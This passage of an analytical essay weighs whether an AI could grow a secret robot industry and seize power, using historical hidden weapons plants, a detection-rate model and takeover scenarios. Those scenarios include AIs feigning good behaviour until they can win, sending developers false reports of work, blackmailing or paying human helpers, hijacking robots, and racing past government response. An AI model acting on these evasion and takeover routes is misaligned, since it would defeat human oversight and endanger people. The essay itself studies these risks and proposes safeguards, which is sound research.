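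Analysts saw at least five of the ten plants before they understood what they were for. Besides Tarmiya and the two at Yongbyon, American analysts had noticed tunnels of unclear purpose at Fordow and a large unexplained building at Al Kibar. Syria had put false walls and a roof around the Al Kibar reactor to disguise its shape, and had buried the cooling pipes. The analysts recognised the building as a reactor only after they saw photographs of the inside. A convincing cover story may therefore help a hidden builder more than a remote site.

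Reusing a plant's design makes a cover story harder to maintain. The allies bombed Ash Sharqat because it looked like Tarmiya, and analysts recognised the second Yongbyon plant because it looked like Kangson. An industry that grows by building copies of the same factory would have this weakness at every site, unless it gave each one a different exterior.

### What the record leaves out

The table contains only plants that somebody found or that their owners revealed, so it makes discovery look more likely, and quicker, than it really is. The recent rows are the most misleading. A plant that a government began in 2024 can be in the table only if outsiders found it within two years, while one that will stay secret for 18 years, as the Soviet programme did, would not appear until 2042. Some programmes are also revealed only when their owners choose. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled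 them before its president announced this in 1993, although other governments had long suspected the programme. A robot industry could therefore stay hidden for longer than these cases suggest.

State protection made secret weapons plants easier to hide than a private robot factory would be. The Soviet Union had closed towns and separate courts for the programme's staff, and Iraq made its biological weapons scientists sign a document accepting execution if they talked. Both could also refuse entry to foreigners. A company, or an AI acting through one, would have none of these powers, and local police or tax inspectors could visit. This disadvantage would disappear if a government sheltered the industry. But rival governments search hard for each other's weapons and not yet for robot factories, which helps the builder whether or not a state is involved.

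Because insiders played such an important part in exposing these plants, an industry run mostly by robots would be harder to expose than they were. This advantage would be smaller at the start, when the industry would still need people to build its first sites and sell it machines.

None of these programmes had to double repeatedly while hidden, which counts heavily against a secret robot industry. Iraq spent nine years and $5–10 billion on its nuclear programme. By the end, it had eight calutrons running in a hall designed for 70, and an unfinished copy of the plant. If all 70 had worked as designed, they would have made 15 to 30 kilograms of bomb material a year. A 100-tonne seed that doubled every year would have grown to 51,200 tonnes in those nine years, and to 26 million tonnes in the 18 years that the Soviet secret lasted.

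## How growth rate affects the chance of staying hidden

Each new plant gives outsiders another chance to find a hidden industry. But an industry that grows quickly spends little time at each size, so it may be very large before anyone finds it. A simple model shows how these two effects combine. It is only an illustration, and its detection rate is assumed, not measured.

### A model of detection

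Suppose a base consists of identical units of plant weighing 100 tonnes each, and outsiders have a chance k of discovering each unit in any year. The base's exposure can be counted in unit-years, so that ten units standing for six months make five unit-years. A base that grows at rate r and adds ΔN units accumulates ΔN / r unit-years, and the chance that it is still secret is

P = e^(−kΔN / r)

This falls to one half when

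ΔN = 0.693r / k

which is the median size added before discovery.

With k at 1 per cent, the median size at discovery is about 49 units if r is 0.7 per year, and about 1,100 if r is 16. The slower rate is close to the estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* for a whole automated economy with construction delays. The faster rate corresponds to the 16-day doubling time of the solar power system in the same series. Both bases accumulate 69 unit-years by the median time of discovery. Starting from one unit, the slow base takes 5.6 years to do this and the fast base takes a little over five months.

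| Units added | Chance of still being secret at r = 0.7 | Chance of still being secret at r = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 99% |
| 100 | 24% | 94% |
| 1,000 | less than 1 in a million | 54% |
| 10,000 | effectively zero | 0.2% |

Nobody knows the right value of k. The ten weapons plants and programmes in the earlier table stayed secret for a total of about 58 years before they were discovered, which gives a discovery rate of 17 per cent a year for each one. At that rate, the medians would fall to about 3 and 64 units. But the table leaves out every plant that nobody has found, and a weapons plant is usually much bigger than 100 tonnes, so k for a small robot workshop is probably well below 17 per cent.

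### What happens after discovery

A base keeps growing while governments decide what to do about it. If they take three months to stop it, the slow base grows by a factor of 1.2, from about 50 units to 59, and the fast base by a factor of 55, from about 1,100 units to 60,000.

Three months would be a quick response. Israel bombed the Al Kibar reactor about six months after its agents copied the photographs, and in six months the fast base would grow 3,000-fold. The United States bombed Fordow in June 2025, almost 16 years after the plant was publicly announced. Even the slow base would grow about 60,000-fold in that time, if it found enough materials and energy. Governments can therefore control a slow-growing base only if they act on what they know.

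Cutting off supplies could work faster than bombing if the base still imported some of its parts. At 99 per cent closure, growing 55-fold takes imports equal to more than half the base's present weight. Unless the base had stockpiled that much, an embargo would stop it well before the three months were over. But the embargo would have to cover every supplier, including smugglers.

### Where the model fails

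The model gives both bases the same detection rate per unit, but the fast base's rate should be much higher. At 100 million joules per kilogram, each 100-tonne unit of the slow base draws about 220 kilowatts for construction, while each unit of the fast base draws about 5 megawatts. By the time the fast base had added 1,100 units, it would need 5.6 gigawatts, which would require about 140 square kilometres of Binder's solar film. It would also put up new buildings constantly, and sites are easiest to notice during construction.

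If the chance of discovery is proportional to power use, k rises by the same factor as r, and the median is 49 units for both bases. The fast base reaches that size in three months, compared with 5.6 years for the slow one, and grows 55-fold during a three-month response. Fast growth therefore probably helps a base more by outpacing the response than by avoiding discovery. The fast base would be harder to discover if its machines took less energy to make. At 13 million joules per kilogram, the figure for Binder's smelting cell, k would be about 3 per cent and the median about 370 units.

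The chance of discovery also rises with size. One 100-tonne unit in a rented factory might attract no attention, but a site that draws a gigawatt would be very hard to overlook. A base would therefore probably be discovered at around the size where it stopped looking like an ordinary business, whatever its growth rate. Discoveries are also not independent, because one exposed site can lead investigators to the rest.

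Slow intelligence work has the same effect as a slow response. If an analyst first examines a satellite image two months after it was taken, the slow base has grown by an eighth in that time and the fast base has grown 14-fold.

These growth rates are probably too high for a secret base. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gets its annual doubling from 398 industries that supply one another in the right proportions. A secret base would have only a few of those industries. It could buy its other inputs, which would leave records, or try to make everything itself, in which case the minimum size of a chip factory would be an obstacle. If this lowered the growth rate r to 0.2, the median would be 14 units, after more than 13 years. The 16-day doubling time requires a complete set of new technologies and factories built next to each other.

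Fast growth therefore makes a base harder to hide, and a base that grows fast and stays secret looks unlikely without a major advance in manufacturing. But many accounts of AI takeover do not depend on a secret base.

### Robots that people build openly

Holden Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could also run several hundred million copies of it for a year. He expects companies to put the copies to work and give them control of vehicles, robots and perhaps weapons. If the AIs wanted to overthrow humanity, he thinks they would mostly behave well until they could act together and win.

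In this scenario, satellites and customs records would show only a booming economy. Observers could count the robots, but they couldn't tell from the count what the AIs controlling them intended. Davidson and Hadshar write in Forethought's note that a faster industrial boom could bring takeover sooner, because many routes to takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that she expects every country to depend on a fully automated military once AI and robots can run the whole of AI production better without people. She thinks AI systems could then take over easily if they wanted to.

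Robots could be dangerous well before that, and the threat might come from people. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, considers what a hostile state or a rogue AI could do with robots that other people had bought. In the paper's example, hijacked drones and vehicles carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while driverless cars and trains block the roads and railway. The attack endangers a million people and disrupts a third of America's container shipping capacity.

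The attacker would need access to the robots' software but no factories. Vermeer and colleagues worry about a flaw common to many robots, which might let an enemy take control of millions of them with one software update. Differences between makers' systems would give some protection, although several of the largest humanoid makers use the same Nvidia computing modules. Today's robots are too few and too clumsy to cause a catastrophe on this scale, but the danger will grow with the number of capable robots, whether or not anyone builds a hidden factory.

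### People who carry out an AI's instructions

An AI without robots could direct people instead, and employers may make this normal. Davidson and Hadshar imagine manual workers carrying phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI can watch and advise them as they work. They estimate a tenfold gain in output, combining a factor of about two from more productive workers, three from better-run organisations and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. Even if the gain were much smaller, many employers would want it, and their workers would get used to following an AI's instructions without knowing the overall plan.

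An AI could also recruit helpers. Karnofsky lists deception, blackmail and sincere promises of good treatment after a takeover as ways to do this. Helpers could rent servers and buy property in their own names, or the AI could sign contracts electronically and pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory to another RAND study, suggests an AI might steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use it to hire people.

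Paying people seems the most practical of these methods, because a builder or lorry driver rarely needs to know who the final customer is. But human helpers make the project easier to discover. Someone the AI has blackmailed has a strong motive to go to the police, and a theft large enough to pay for a factory would prompt an investigation. People can also stop work once they realise what they are building.

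### Protection by a company or a government

Karnofsky thinks the AIs would want at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. If helpers owned it on paper, the authorities might find it hard to recognise the danger or to act. AIs might also use their own developer's computers as a headquarters and send the company false reports of useful work. This hides only computing, because managers who visited a factory would notice that the goods on its books did not exist.

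An AI headquarters could become too dangerous to attack. Karnofsky compares it to a small country that others leave alone because it could do them serious damage. Others might know that AIs ran the headquarters and had done some unethical things, yet still disagree about how serious the threat was. The response time in the model could then become very long even if discovery came early.

The AIs could also make a deal with a real government. Binder argues that some country would always welcome automated industry, and a government eager for the wealth might not look closely at what its AI partner wanted.

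Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian states might fall behind in developing advanced AI but still lead in using it to build industry. They also ask whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. A country with a fifth of world output that doubled its output every year would equal all the others combined after two years if theirs stayed constant. Rivals would therefore have strong reasons to respond early, but many might respond by building faster themselves.

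A government that shelters an AI's factories keeps some power over them because it controls the roads, the grid and the army. That power lasts only as long as those remain under human control. Binder expects an automated state to need fewer and fewer soldiers, so the same boom that made the deal attractive could also take away the government's means of control.

### Replicators with a small footprint

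Cotra suggests that AI software might eventually run in microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours, using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. In Cotra and Lee, she describes how a superintelligent AI in a data centre could achieve something similar without first building a robot economy. It would direct people and robots in laboratory research to create a small, partly biological replicator. She finds it hard to give this path a very low probability. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks the technology could take decades to develop.

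Such a replicator would need no mines or power lines, and its makers might need only a few laboratories. If it doubled every day and nothing limited it, its mass would grow by a factor of more than 10²⁷ in three months. Heat and a lack of food would slow its growth long before any government did. Controls would therefore have to work before release, at the laboratory and at the firms that supply it.

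Forethought says, however, that to replace human industry, microscopic replicators would also need to build the machines that build all other machines, perhaps by following an instinct to stop copying at some point or by taking instructions from AIs. Bacteria may be too simple for this, so Davidson and Hadshar look at animals with brains. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. This shows that complicated bodies can multiply quickly, but rats eat food made by other organisms and don't build machines.

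### Would an AI attack the people it needs?

Cotra argues that an AI would destroy itself by killing the people it still needed. This gives sceptics a reason to doubt that an early attack would make sense for the AI, or that it would kill everyone.

RAND's 2025 study of extinction supports part of their case. Michael Vermeer, who led it, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started with the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tested it against nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change. They concluded that detonating all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000, and even a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of diseases might kill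 nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

The team lists four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the goal of doing so
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to carry on without human support

The last of these matters because the AI would have to hunt for survivors after the economy that supplied its fuel and spare parts had collapsed.

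Climate change came closest to disproving the team's hypothesis. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to RAND's full report, as quoted by The Sociable, this "would require hiding actions from human observers". That would be extremely difficult, because even spread over ten years, the emissions would be thousands of times larger than the illegal CFC-11 emissions that monitoring stations traced to eastern China. The gases would therefore be a serious threat only if people could not shut down the factories after finding them.

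*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI could take control without killing everyone first. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that gained control in a similar way could keep people working while it built their replacements, however long that took. When a reader objected that the argument needed more concrete methods, the reply was that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, or have people build a weapon under a false pretext.

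This is a good answer to the claim that dependence rules out takeover. But Germany already had an army in the country when it bombed Rotterdam, so an AI would need some comparable force, such as robots or loyal human troops. Workers also keep some power over a ruler who needs them. Dutch railway workers went on strike in September 1944, and the Germans had to bring in their own staff to run trains. An AI with no staff of its own would have more trouble with a strike.

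Machines can depend on people to different degrees, and Cotra distinguishes three thresholds in Planned Obsolescence. At "adequacy", machines can barely keep an industry going without people, and output collapses. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the industry more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. An AI would be safest waiting for supremacy in the industries that make and power its chips, but it could survive an attack any time after adequacy.

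Suppose that losing all human workers cut an AI economy's output by 95 per cent, and that the rest could grow at 0.7 a year. The economy would recover its former size in a little over four years. An AI that feared people were about to shut it down might accept that loss. The growth rate is the weak point of this calculation, because an economy that had just lost most of its industries would lack many of the parts it needed to rebuild them. The sceptics' argument also offers little protection against an AI that overestimates how well it could manage without people.

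### Safeguards for robots

Safeguards for openly built robots aim to keep people in control of machines that already exist. Vermeer and colleagues recommend designing robots for safety from the start, then setting security standards, and using liability, regulation and bans for the remaining risks. They want most robots to be specialised, with no more strength, sensors or computing power than the job requires, since a hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hijacked humanoid.

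They also suggest rules that regulators could apply in some settings:

- Mobile robots would run on narrow AI, and a general AI could not write or install their control software without a person's approval.
- Robots would accept wireless signals only from authorised sources and install updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station.
- Authorised people would have an encrypted channel for taking control, and robots would have a safe way to shut down.
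- Radio transmitters would keep robots away from sensitive places such as oil refineries.
- Robots would broadcast their position and status to people and machines nearby.
- Some household and care robots would have limits on their speed, reach and grip.

Updating robots only by cable would stop an attacker from hijacking them over the air while they worked. It would do less against an attacker inside the manufacturer, because the malicious update would come through the authorised stations. A humanoid that charges every few hours could receive it within a day. Manufacturers could limit the damage by updating a few robots first and waiting before updating the rest.

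The rule limiting robots to narrow AI might be the hardest to keep. Cotra expects general-purpose AI to finally make robots useful for unfamiliar physical work, so companies would lose a lot of money by leaving it out. They could also comply on paper by giving each robot a narrow controller and letting a general AI assign its tasks. Vermeer and colleagues warn that companies may follow the wording of a ban while avoiding its purpose, and that inspectors would struggle to check so many machines. They find few, if any, restrictions that would apply everywhere without economic cost.

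They still want governments to start now, while robot makers can change their designs cheaply, and they cite aviation as an industry where dedicated safety agencies have worked. An American regulator would also need to test imported robots, since most humanoids come from China. But rules for robots on the market would not bind a hostile state that built its own, a case the paper excludes, and the rules would not stop an AI from hiring people.

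The proposals also put no limit on robots that make other robots. Vermeer and colleagues would consider banning fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials. Governments could similarly require people to carry out an essential step in robot production, such as installing the processors. They could then stop an openly built robot industry from growing, but only while the machines could not do that step themselves. A country that refused the rule could also expand its robot industry faster.
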